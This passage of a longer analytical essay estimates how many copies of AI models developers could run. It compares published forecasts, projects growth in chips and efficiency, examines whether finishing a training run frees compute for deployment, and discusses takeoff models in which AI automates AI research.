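| Karnofsky | Training run, 10³⁰ FLOP | Not given | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy | Copies | Human | 317 million copy-years |
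| Steinhardt | Training run, 10²⁸ FLOP | 2030 | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP | 240,000 | 5 × human | 1.8 million years of work |
| Amodei | Training cluster | About 2027 | Not given | Copies | 10–100 × human | Millions of copies |
| *Counting AGIs*, fixed ratio | Training cluster, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2030 | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 33,000–384,000 | Human | 7,814–90,234 |
| *Counting AGIs*, chips | 102 million H100-equivalents | 2030 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 33,000–384,000 | Human | 20–225 million |
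| *Counting AGIs*, flat cost | ChatGPT's traffic, scaled up 9,000-fold | 2030 | 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP | 384,000 | Human | 6.1 billion |
| Aschenbrenner | Half of a fleet of tens of millions of GPUs | About 2027 | $30 per million tokens | 48,000 | Human | 100 million, day and night |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's compute | End of 2027 | 4 × 10¹² FLOP | Copies | 430–667 tokens/s | 600,000–1 million copies |
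| Denain and colleagues, tokens | OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference | 2025 | 1–6 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 240,000–8 million | Not used | 7 million full-time workers |
| Denain and colleagues, brain | The same chips | 2025 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker | Not used | Human | 100,000, day and night |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | Chips from HBM shipped 2025–27 | End of 2027 | Not given | Copies | Not given | 33–171 million agents |
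| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | End of 2027 | 10¹¹ FLOP | Copies | Probably 20 tokens/s or more | 1.9 billion agents |

The results in the last column are in different units, so comparing the numbers directly can mislead. Dean's million copies would do more work than Davidson's 30 million, because each of Dean's runs 50 times as fast, at 500 words a second.

### From 7 million workers to 8 billion

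In 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI. A year later, it estimated that agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, a number over 1,100 times larger. The table below starts with the 2025 estimate and changes one assumption at a time. The table uses a speed of 20 tokens a second for each DeepSeek agent, the slowest target that Artificial Analysis sets for that model.

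| Change | Factor | Full-time workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | – | 7 million |
| Count all of OpenAI's chips | × 2.3 | 16 million |
| Count the world's chips at the end of 2025 | × 13.6 | 219 million |
| Count the chips from memory shipped in 2025–27 | × 5.5 | 1.2 billion |
| Use DeepSeek V4 Pro's output per unit of computing power | × 1.0 | 1.2 billion |
| Count each agent as one worker | × 4.7 | 5.7 billion |
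| Compare a 168-hour week with a 40-hour week | × 1.4 | 8 billion |

The choice of whose chips to count accounts for a factor of 31, or about half of the gap between the estimates on a logarithmic scale. Forecast growth in the chip supply accounts for another quarter.

Output per unit of computing power is nearly the same in the two estimates. Denain and colleagues' figures imply 458 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, and 57.5 agents at 20 tokens a second imply 460. The match is partly a coincidence. If the agents ran at 60 tokens a second, the output factor would be 3 and the factor for counting agents as workers would drop to 1.6, but their product would still be 4.7.

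That factor of 4.7 comes from counting sessions instead of measuring finished work. An agent writing 20 tokens a second produces 576,000 tokens in eight hours, about a fifth of the 2.7 million that equal one person's day of work in the 2025 estimate. If the 2025 conversion is right and applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents working as many hours as 8 billion employees would produce only as much as 1.7 billion employees.

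The last factor, weekends, makes a small difference. The 2025 estimate counts three eight-hour shifts a day, and Li and Bye also count weekends.

Running frontier models instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro would divide the 8 billion by 11 to 57, reversing much of the increase. The fleet would then run between 0.4 and 2 agents per H100-equivalent, fewer than the five round-the-clock workers in the 2025 estimate. Even so, the total in Epoch AI's newer estimate for frontier models is at least 20 times as high as the 2025 total.

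### Facts, definitions and forecasts

Companies could settle some of these disagreements by publishing more data. OpenAI knows how many chips it uses, how large GPT-5 is and how many tokens it processes, but outsiders have to infer all of this. Even chip sales are estimated indirectly. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* divides a company's revenue from a whole line of business by an estimated average price per chip.

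The size of the fleet is one of the better-known inputs. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total in 2025 runs from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a factor of two. The range spans a factor of six for GPT-5's active parameters and a factor of ten for the tokens it uses to do an hour of human work. Better measurements of tokens per task would therefore improve the 2025 estimate more than a better count of chips would.

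The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. More data wouldn't settle whether to count one company's chips or the world's, how long a working week to assume, or what qualifies as a worker. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reserves the term "digital employee" for an agent that can take a rough request and keep working on it through an eight-hour day. Li and Bye's agents run nonstop, but many real sessions spend most of their time waiting for a person's next instruction. If a provider had somewhere to store their caches, it could keep far more of those sessions open on the same chips, but the total amount of work done wouldn't increase.

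Forecasts for future years differ much more on compute per token than on the number of chips. Dean's and Li's projections of chip production through 2027 differ by less than 20%. For 2030, the highest estimate of compute per token in *Counting AGIs* is about 60,000 times the lowest. The highest is unrealistic because it holds training data at GPT-3's level, but the lowest requires compute per token to stay the same for years while models improve. Aschenbrenner's similar assumption about prices was, if anything, cautious at first, since OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025, a third of the price he used.

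The uncertainty about cost in 2027 comes mostly from not knowing which model the agents will run on. Li's fleet could run 30 to 60 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with Claude Fable 5, so the number of useful agents depends heavily on how many jobs DeepSeek V4 Pro can do well enough.

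## How fast the number grows after a model is released

A developer whose chips can run a million copies of a model on release day will be able to run more a year later. It can add chips, buy chips better suited to inference and improve its serving software. It can also switch to a newer model that does the same work with less computation. Copies of the newer model aren't copies of the released one, so growth after release has to be counted at a fixed level of ability.

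### More chips

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates sales of each type of chip and converts them into H100-equivalents. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) report that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

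The rates differ because one measures growth in total computing power and the other measures growth in the amount manufacturers add each year. In the simplified example below, manufacturers add 1 unit of computing power in 2022, 6 units in 2023, and 2.5 times the previous year's amount each year after that.

| Year | Added | Total at year's end | Growth of the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | – |
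| 2023 | 6 | 7 | × 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | × 3.1 |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | × 2.7 |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153.3 | × 2.6 |

Because of the surge in 2023, the total grows faster than the additions for several years, but the gap shrinks. Growth of 2.6-fold is therefore a better estimate for the coming year than 3.3-fold. New chips also make up most of the total. In the example, chips added during 2026 provide 61% of the computing power at the end of that year.

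Some evidence suggests that additions have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026). Sales of a new generation can immediately make up for falling sales of the old one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 681,000 in the fourth, when it also sold its first 201,000 B200s, which are more powerful. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

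A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's fleet grew 4.4-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on compute at fourfold a year for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and threefold for OpenAI. But Epoch AI expects the top labs' growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI held about 11% of that compute at the end of 2025. If its fleet kept growing 4.4-fold a year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, OpenAI would have every AI chip in the world in a little over four years.

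### Better chips and better software

In November 2026, Li published an estimate that the world's capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, based on chip sales and Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. Over the same year, 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run 77% more agents than a year earlier (4.6 / 2.6 = 1.77).

Growth in memory bandwidth makes this plausible. The combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and bandwidth often limits how fast chips can generate text. This is only partial confirmation, because both calculations use the same sales data. Both also count chips when they ship, which can be months before a data centre switches them on.

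Epoch AI separately estimates that the world's inference capacity more than triples each year. The estimate is based on a model like Kimi K2.6. In late 2025, the world's chips could have run such a model at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on session length. At 10 tokens a second each, that would be 50 million to 2 billion copies.

These growth rates come from more and better chips and appear to leave out serving software, which also improves quickly. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* cites the speed of software development as a reason to test continuously, since fixed benchmarks soon become obsolete, but it gives no yearly rate of improvement. Adopting a technique such as speculative decoding helps a developer only once, and most large providers probably use it already.

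### The falling price of the same performance

Outsiders cannot directly measure how much less computation newer closed models need to match older ones, so researchers track prices. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

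Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In January 2025, scoring 75% with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

That is much faster than the average, partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices initially fall by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, slowing to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for being first. The rate also varies by task, from 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games to 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics.

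An earlier study by Epoch AI found a far wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. It compared prices per token, which can mislead when a cheaper model writes more tokens to answer the same question. Roodman's cost per question includes those extra tokens.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline over 2025 and 2026. He matched 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a token at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The prices of individual models fell only about 10% a year, so most of the decline came from new models rather than price cuts on old ones.

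Roodman's 13-fold figure is probably higher than Zhu's twofold mostly because Roodman focuses on the cheapest option, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value. For projecting copies, Roodman's measure is closer to what a developer could achieve if it always switched to the most efficient model. But the cheapest model may belong to a rival, and a model that matches another on science questions may be worse at long tasks. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed Zhu's ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6.

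### Why the rates can't be multiplied

Multiplying the 4.6-fold growth in capacity by the 13-fold fall in price would give 60 times as many copies after a year. This counts some of the same improvements twice. The price of a task is roughly:

price = (cost of a chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour) × tokens per task × markup

A chip that generates twice as many tokens for the same money halves the price of a task and also adds to the growth in capacity. Markups cause a different error, because a company can cut its price without gaining capacity. If it charges four times its costs when it releases a model and twice its costs once a rival catches up, the price halves, but its chips can't run any more copies. Markups can also be negative. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the price decline may be a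 subsidy.

The 13-fold fall in price can be roughly corrected for better chips. Multiplying Epoch AI's 1.49-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar by the 1.77 for better inference performance gives about 2.6 times as much inference per dollar each year. Dividing the fall in price by this leaves about 4.9-fold for more efficient models, better software and lower markups combined. Multiplying that by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity gives about 23-fold, compared with 60-fold without the correction.

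The 4.9 figure is imprecise because it combines rates from different periods. Computing power per dollar, for instance, improves in spurts. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's margins are relatively high, so a change in them would affect the cost of AI without changing what any chip can do.

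### One year from a million copies

The projection below starts with a developer that can run 1 million copies of its new model. It assumes that the share of chips used for inference, the speed of each copy and the length of sessions stay the same.

| Growth over one year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing power | × 2.6 | × 2.6 | × 4.4 |
| Inference per unit of computing power | × 1.15 | × 1.77 | × 1.77 |
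| Cheaper models and better software | × 1 | × 1.8 | × 4.9 |
| Copies at the same ability | 3 million | 8 million | 38 million |

In the low case, the developer's fleet grows only as fast as the world's, and its inference capacity triples, about the rate Epoch AI estimates for a model like Kimi K2.6. This case also assumes that no newer model does the same work more cheaply. That would be unusual, but the evidence for cheaper substitutes comes from benchmarks, and there may be no cheaper substitute for the kind of work the copies do.

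The middle case uses Li's growth in capacity. For cheaper models, it takes the 4.7-fold yearly fall in price that Roodman and Bye found two years after a performance level was first reached, and divides it by 2.6 to remove the effect of better chips. Most of any launch premium has probably gone after two years. The result may understate growth in the first year, when engineers have had the least time to make the model efficient.

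In the high case, the developer's fleet grows as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, and all of the 4.9-fold gain comes from better models and software rather than lower markups. This is not an upper limit. If the price decline slows steadily from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold a year over two years, prices fall about 38-fold in the first year. Counting all of that as real efficiency would raise the result to around 110 million copies, but this would be correct only if launch premiums played no part in the early fall.

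About 8 million copies is a reasonable central estimate. A fast-growing developer could run 38 million, but only if it replaced the original model with an unusually efficient successor. It could run 7.8 million copies of the original model.

New chips add little in the first few weeks after release, because threefold growth in a year is about 10% a month. A developer can't do much to add chips faster after seeing how good its model is, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. But a more efficient model can raise the number suddenly, because it can replace the old one on chips that are already running.

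### Larger models and longer reasoning

Developers can use some of these gains to run a more capable model rather than more copies. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers follow the square-root rule, the number of active parameters rises about 2.2-fold a year. A 4.6-fold increase in inference capacity would then let developers run about twice as many copies of each year's best model, compared with 4.6 times as many if the model stayed the same size.

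This is often a sensible choice, because a customer may pay a high price for a model that can do a task that today's model can't. Other customers would rather have many cheap copies, so a developer can sell both kinds of model.

Longer reasoning uses up capacity in the same way, because each task takes more tokens. Zhu found that reasoning models increased tokens per task faster than token prices fell, so buyers' cost per completed task stopped falling.

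The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes the same tension. Reasoning models do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them, while the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. Ord has argued that the cost of running reasoning models will be a lasting burden, because it recurs with each use and can't be spread over many users as the cost of training can. Epoch AI agreed in its reply that the cost applies to every use, but thought the burden might not persist because the cost of reaching a given ability falls so fast.

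The number of copies that can run at a given level of ability can grow several-fold in a year, because running a model at that level takes less compute over time. The number of copies of the best model may barely rise over the same period, because developers keep using the efficiency gains to make it larger or let it reason for longer.

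## Whether the end of training frees a cluster for deployment

Suppose a developer finishes training a model that can do most of a skilled professional's work. The training chips are then idle, so engineers load the model onto all of them, and within days the developer has a workforce of millions. The LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* predicts that if developers reach AGI with something like today's language models, the training hardware will be able to run millions of copies at once. The post says a large overhang is dangerous because it could speed up the arrival of much more powerful AI.

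A new workforce of AI copies can appear at the end of training only if four conditions hold. The training cluster must be free at that point, and it must be good at inference. It must also be large compared with the chips already serving customers, or it will add relatively few copies. Finally, the new model must be much more capable than the models already running, or the developer will only be able to do more of the same kind of work.

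### What the chips do when a run ends

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, uses a small part of the developer's research chips. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

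MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%. OpenAI is the only frontier developer of the three, and its share has probably fallen since 2024. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5's run cost less than the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024, it accounted for less than 6% of the projected 2025 spending.

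These are shares of spending, which is a better measure here than FLOP because ending a run frees chip time, however efficiently the run was using it. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, since they keep chips busier than experiments do.

Training's share of compute can peak above its yearly average, however. If OpenAI had done all its final training for 2024 in one 100-day run, that run would have occupied about 35% of its research chips. In an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train its Mythos model. He said the reinforcement learning that followed used no more than that at any one time. Anthropic had multiple gigawatts in total. If it had two gigawatts, the run would have used at most a tenth of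 its compute.

Patel gave several reasons a developer can't simply put its whole fleet into one run. Gathering that many chips in one place is hard, and so is coordinating a run across several sites. In reinforcement learning, having the model make more attempts doesn't always improve it.

When pre-training ends, developers usually use the chips for reinforcement learning, experiments or the next model. They reportedly give each research team a compute budget in advance, and the teams queue enough experiments to use all of it. A developer can still move the chips to inference, but only by giving up other work.

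### Whether training chips are good at inference

A training cluster can run the finished model well. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training needs very fast connections between chips, because every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Deployment doesn't need all of those connections, since separate copies of the model can run on separate groups of chips, but having them does no harm. DeepSeek served its V3 model on the same kind of chip it had used for training.

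SemiAnalysis calls reinforcement learning "inference heavy", and chips used for it spend most of their time on inference. A cluster in this stage is already running many copies of the model, all working on practice problems. Moving it to deployment would give the copies useful work without greatly increasing their number.

### How many copies a switch would add

The size of the gain depends on how much compute already goes to inference. If the new model has replaced the old one on all of the inference chips, then:

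largest possible increase = 1 ÷ share of compute already used for inference

Epoch AI estimated that inference took about 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Moving the other 56% to inference would multiply the number of copies by about 2.3, but OpenAI would have to stop all training and experiments.

Moving only the final run's chips to deployment would add far fewer copies. At 9.6% of R&D compute, the final run uses about 5% of the whole fleet, so moving its chips would increase the number of copies by 12%. Even if the final run took 30% of R&D compute, more than Denain and Wu found at any of the three companies, the increase would be 38%. The table compares several cases with ordinary fleet growth, based on the 4.4-fold increase in OpenAI's fleet during 2025.

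| Chips moved to inference | Share of all compute | Copies of the new model | Months of ordinary growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final runs, at OpenAI's yearly average | 5% | × 1.12 | 1 |
| Final runs, at MiniMax's share | 13% | × 1.29 | 2 |
| A year of OpenAI's final runs, done in 100 days | 20% | × 1.45 | 3 |
| All training and experiments | 56% | × 2.3 | 7 |

Patel's breakdown for a typical leading lab gives similar results. He puts research at 50% of compute, development of the actual model at 10% and inference at 40%. Moving the 10% to inference would increase the number of copies by a quarter, and moving the research compute as well would multiply the original number by 2.5.

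The limit is higher at Anthropic. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Switching all of its compute to serving customers could therefore more than triple the number of copies. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million. If Anthropic's computing power grows about as fast, it triples in nine or ten months.

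The limit of 2.3 for OpenAI may be slightly too high. Epoch AI later described the 2025 split as roughly even, which would lower the limit to 2. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI's total probably leaves out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including them might add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. All of this added compute is used for inference, so the inference share would rise from 44% to 55%, and a full switch to inference would multiply the number of copies by only 1.8.

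A bigger uncertainty is which chips are used for research and which serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) measures fleets by their peak 8-bit operations per second, but at the same peak speed, GB300s can run about ten times as many agents as H100s. If OpenAI did all its research on GB300s and served customers only on H100s, moving all the research chips to serving customers would multiply the number of copies by about 14. If it used H100s for research and GB300s for customers, the move would add only 13%. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet consisted mostly of Blackwell chips, the GB300's generation, so it probably used many of them for both purposes. A developer also has good reason to serve customers on the chips that are best at inference.

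A count based on the training cluster will usually underestimate how many copies the whole company can run, because the inference fleet provides much more computing power than the final training run uses. OpenAI's inference chips provided about eight times as much as its final runs used on average.

### The argument for an equal split

Erdil proposed, in an article for Epoch AI, that a developer should split its compute about evenly between training and inference. He began with the apparent coincidence that a year of OpenAI's inference took about as much compute as training a model. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on about 10 trillion tokens, which by the 3D rule takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

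His explanation was the trade between training compute and inference compute. Suppose that increasing training compute by β factors of ten allows a developer to cut inference compute by α factors of ten, with no loss of quality. Total compute is then lowest when:

share of compute used for training = α ÷ (α + β)

If the trade is one for one, an even split is best. If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, α is 2, β is 1 and training should get two thirds. Erdil checked this case with a budget of 300 units. Starting from 150 units each, a developer that raises training compute by 26% and cuts inference compute by 37% uses 283 units. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315, so shifting further toward training no longer helps.

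The formula also limits how many copies a developer could gain by switching its training compute to inference. If the developer has split its compute optimally, the switch multiplies the number of copies by 1 + α/β. This factor is about 1.6 using Villalobos and Atkinson's figures for overtraining, where a 16-fold increase in training compute gives a fivefold saving on inference. It is 3 using their figures for repeated sampling with answers that are easy to check. Both values are rough because they assume that training compute substitutes for inference compute at a constant rate across the whole range of each tradeoff.

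Actual spending fits Erdil's conclusion only if experiments count as training. OpenAI spent about as much on R&D compute as on inference in 2025, but it spent roughly eight times as much on inference as on final training runs, if those runs took the same share of R&D compute as in 2024. Erdil's proof covers the compute used to train and run a given model, but not how much a company should spend on experiments, which can improve many later models. OpenAI's near-equal split is therefore weak evidence for his theory, and reported spending is a better basis for estimating how much compute moves to deployment when training ends.

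Erdil also listed some practical reasons why the split might not be equal. Developers can't predict demand for a model exactly, inference may be more limited by memory bandwidth than training is, and compute used later is cheaper than compute used now.

### Patel's case that compute is moving back to research

Patel expects research to take most of the compute as AI becomes more widely used, whereas many people expect inference to. He says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt of inference, while a megawatt of compute typically costs $10 million to $15 million. As each inference chip earns more, the company can pay for a larger research fleet without adding inference chips. He thinks the leading labs' executives and boards would rather build AGI than return the profit to shareholders.

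The podcast's host asked whether investors would accept this. In his example, a lab has 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt. Raising the share used for training from 60% to 70% would mean giving up $200 billion a year in revenue. Patel thought the labs would do it anyway, because they expect a better model to bring in more revenue later.

Patel believed the shift had already begun about three months before the interview. Anthropic was adding more compute each month, but its monthly gains in revenue had levelled off, so he concluded that a growing share of the new chips was going to R&D. This inference is not very secure, because the gains could also have levelled off due to competition, or because Anthropic was holding back its best model, which Patel mentions as a limit on what the labs can earn per megawatt.

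Spending figures partly support his view. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Anthropic's total compute bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, or about $6.7 billion. That leaves about 40% of Anthropic's bill for everything other than training, compared with less than a third for serving customers in the first half of 2026. The figures for the two periods may use different accounting, though. OpenAI also moved in the other direction, from spending mostly on R&D in 2024 to a roughly even split in 2025.

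Better data may settle the question. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to sharing how it allocates its compute and says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

If Patel is right, the number of copies a lab could add by switching its other compute to inference is growing. When inference falls from 40% of compute to 30%, the largest possible increase rises from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold. But a lab that keeps moving chips into research evidently values them more there.

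### When a developer might switch anyway

A sufficiently valuable model could change that preference, but its copies would have to be worth more than the next model. High profits from inference are not enough, since the leading labs already earn several times the cost of each inference chip and still give much of their compute to R&D. It is most plausible that the copies would be worth more if the model can do whole jobs without help, or if the developer expects further training to bring little improvement. They could also be worth more if they are good researchers, although they would still need chips for their experiments.

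Even then, a company selling two or three times as much AI labour would probably have to lower its prices, so the last chips it moved to deployment would be less profitable than the first.

Developers would give up less by switching a cluster to deployment if training were interrupted. Patel said that OpenAI had stopped training models for two weeks, and complained that safety measures and regulation were slowing the labs down. If a government or an agreement between companies stopped large training runs for much longer, developers would have idle training chips and a strong incentive to run existing models on them. A pause in training could increase the number of copies running, unless its rules also covered inference.

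A delay before release can increase the number of copies more than reusing the training cluster does. In August 2026, Patel said that OpenAI had not released Astra or even made it widely available to its own staff, and that Anthropic was also holding back a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month. If a developer's fleet grows 4.4-fold a year and it holds a model back for six months, it can run about twice as many copies at release as at the end of training. If it also moved all its research chips to inference, the total increase would be nearly fivefold.

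A limited release can leave an even larger deployment overhang. Suppose OpenAI first ran a new model on a tenth of its inference chips. Running it on all of them would multiply the number of copies by 10, and running it on the company's whole fleet, including the chips used for research and training, would multiply the number by 23. The tenfold increase would come from replacing the older model, which can be done in days without taking chips from research. A large AI workforce could therefore appear suddenly, as the original claim says, but the training cluster would supply only a small part of it.

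Renting chips could add more compute than the end of a training run would free. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the deal will cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone equals about a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, which is more than the end of a typical final training run would have freed.

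Few deals can happen this fast. Patel says that cloud companies usually need a customer's commitment before they can borrow the money to build, so most compute has a user well before it is built. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, built its data centres without such a commitment. It could then charge $25 million to $40 million a year per megawatt, two to three times the usual price. Patel thinks Meta is also building compute that it could use or rent out.

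The top labs will have less room to expand through such deals if they keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they took over every other AI chip, they could run five times as many copies starting from a 20% share, but only 25% more starting from an 80% share.

### Many weaker copies first

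Some researchers expect the change to be gradual for a different reason. They think developers will be able to run enormous numbers of weaker models long before any model matches a human expert. By the time a very capable model arrives, earlier models will already be doing some of the work it could do.

The argument begins with a minimum number of copies, which is large whatever the size of the training run. A small run produces a small model, and much of the world's hardware is then available to run it. A very large run produces a model that needs more compute per copy, but it also requires a very large cluster that could run many copies.

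The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If someone used a quarter of them at full speed for a year to train one model, the model would have about 32 trillion parameters under the Chinchilla rule. If FLOP were the only limit, the same chips could then generate about 60 million tokens a second, enough for 6 million copies at 10 tokens a second each. They could run more copies of any smaller model trained by the same rule.

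Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models processed about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, or 220 million a second, and that the frontier labs have a combined staff of around 10,000. If a token had been worth as much as a second of an employee's thinking, OpenAI's models could have done over 20,000 times as much work as all those people together. They did not come close to that, so the average token must have been worth far less.

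AI could therefore overtake people in a field while each token is still worth much less than a second of expert thought. The models would make up for this by thinking for longer, dividing problems into small parts, and producing many solutions and choosing the best. To a user, the system might look like a single very capable AI. As models improved, each unit of work would take fewer tokens, and the human-equivalent workforce would grow in steps, even if each new model replaced the last one overnight.

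This holds only if more copies can make up for less ability. Where they can't, people will do nearly all the work until a model is capable enough, and AI will then overtake them by a wide margin. METR's results on the NanoGPT speedrun fit this second pattern better, since older models made no real progress and newer ones improved the record. But the newer models' gains were small, so even there the first success was not a large jump.

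The evidence favours gradual change more for work whose answers software can check, such as much programming, than for work that depends on judgement or on a long chain of steps, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it. When software can check the answers, many weak attempts can add up to one good result.

### How a small improvement could cause a large jump

The amount of work that AI can do may jump even if its ability improves smoothly. If a person still has to do part of a job, output can rise at most fivefold when the model does 80% of the work, and at most tenfold when it does 90%. When the model does 100%, only the number of copies limits output. A modest improvement from 90% to 100% could therefore put to work many copies that the developer already had the chips to run.

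Companies would probably automate different jobs at different times, because models are already much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Total output would therefore rise more smoothly than the output of any one job. A sudden jump across many jobs is more likely if they all depend on the same missing ability, such as learning from experience over several weeks, and one new model has it.

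The jump would be smaller if the model took a lot of compute to run. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that if developers improve their models by using more inference for each task, they can run fewer copies of each new model at once. If the first model with the missing ability needs ten times as many tokens per task as its predecessor, moving all of OpenAI's research chips to inference would make up for less than a quarter of the difference.

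## What many copies could do for AI research

The frontier AI labs employ around 10,000 people, and one lab may soon have enough chips to run millions of copies of a capable model. If each copy could do the work of one researcher, research effort would rise at least a hundredfold. The copies would make AI software more efficient, so the same chips could run more copies or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. This loop could also occur if the number of copies built up over a year or two, because research effort would still grow.

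### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson built this loop into the model behind his 2023 report on takeoff speeds. The model's main quantity is effective compute, the FLOP used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer can raise it by buying more or better chips or by improving its software. Davidson assumed that, with the algorithms of the early 2020s, 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough to train AI that can do all cognitive work, and that AI able to do a fifth of the work would take a ten-thousandth as much. Takeoff is the time it takes for the effective compute of the largest training run to grow from the smaller amount to the larger.

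The other main inputs are how fast spending on chips and research grows, how much compute each AI system needs to run, and how much chips and software improve with extra research. At each step of a simulation, spending and research raise effective compute, and larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks. AI then takes over those tasks wherever there are enough chips to run it. Automating tasks in chip design and AI research speeds up progress in the next step.

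The size of the gap matters most. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, as training compute has, a 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, it would take 3.4 years. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, which requires average growth of about 22-fold a year. In his model, rising investment and AI's help with research make this growth possible.

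The compute needed to run AI matters less, because anyone able to do a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP would have enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. It would matter more if AI could do all cognitive work after a much smaller training run, or if each copy needed far more compute than Davidson assumed.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Davidson's result to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the points next to it but the slope is very steep. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation. The 10³⁶ FLOP estimate is little more than a guess, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers replace it and the other inputs with their own.

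### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better software leads to more research, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. Which effect is larger depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total effort ever spent on improving it doubles.

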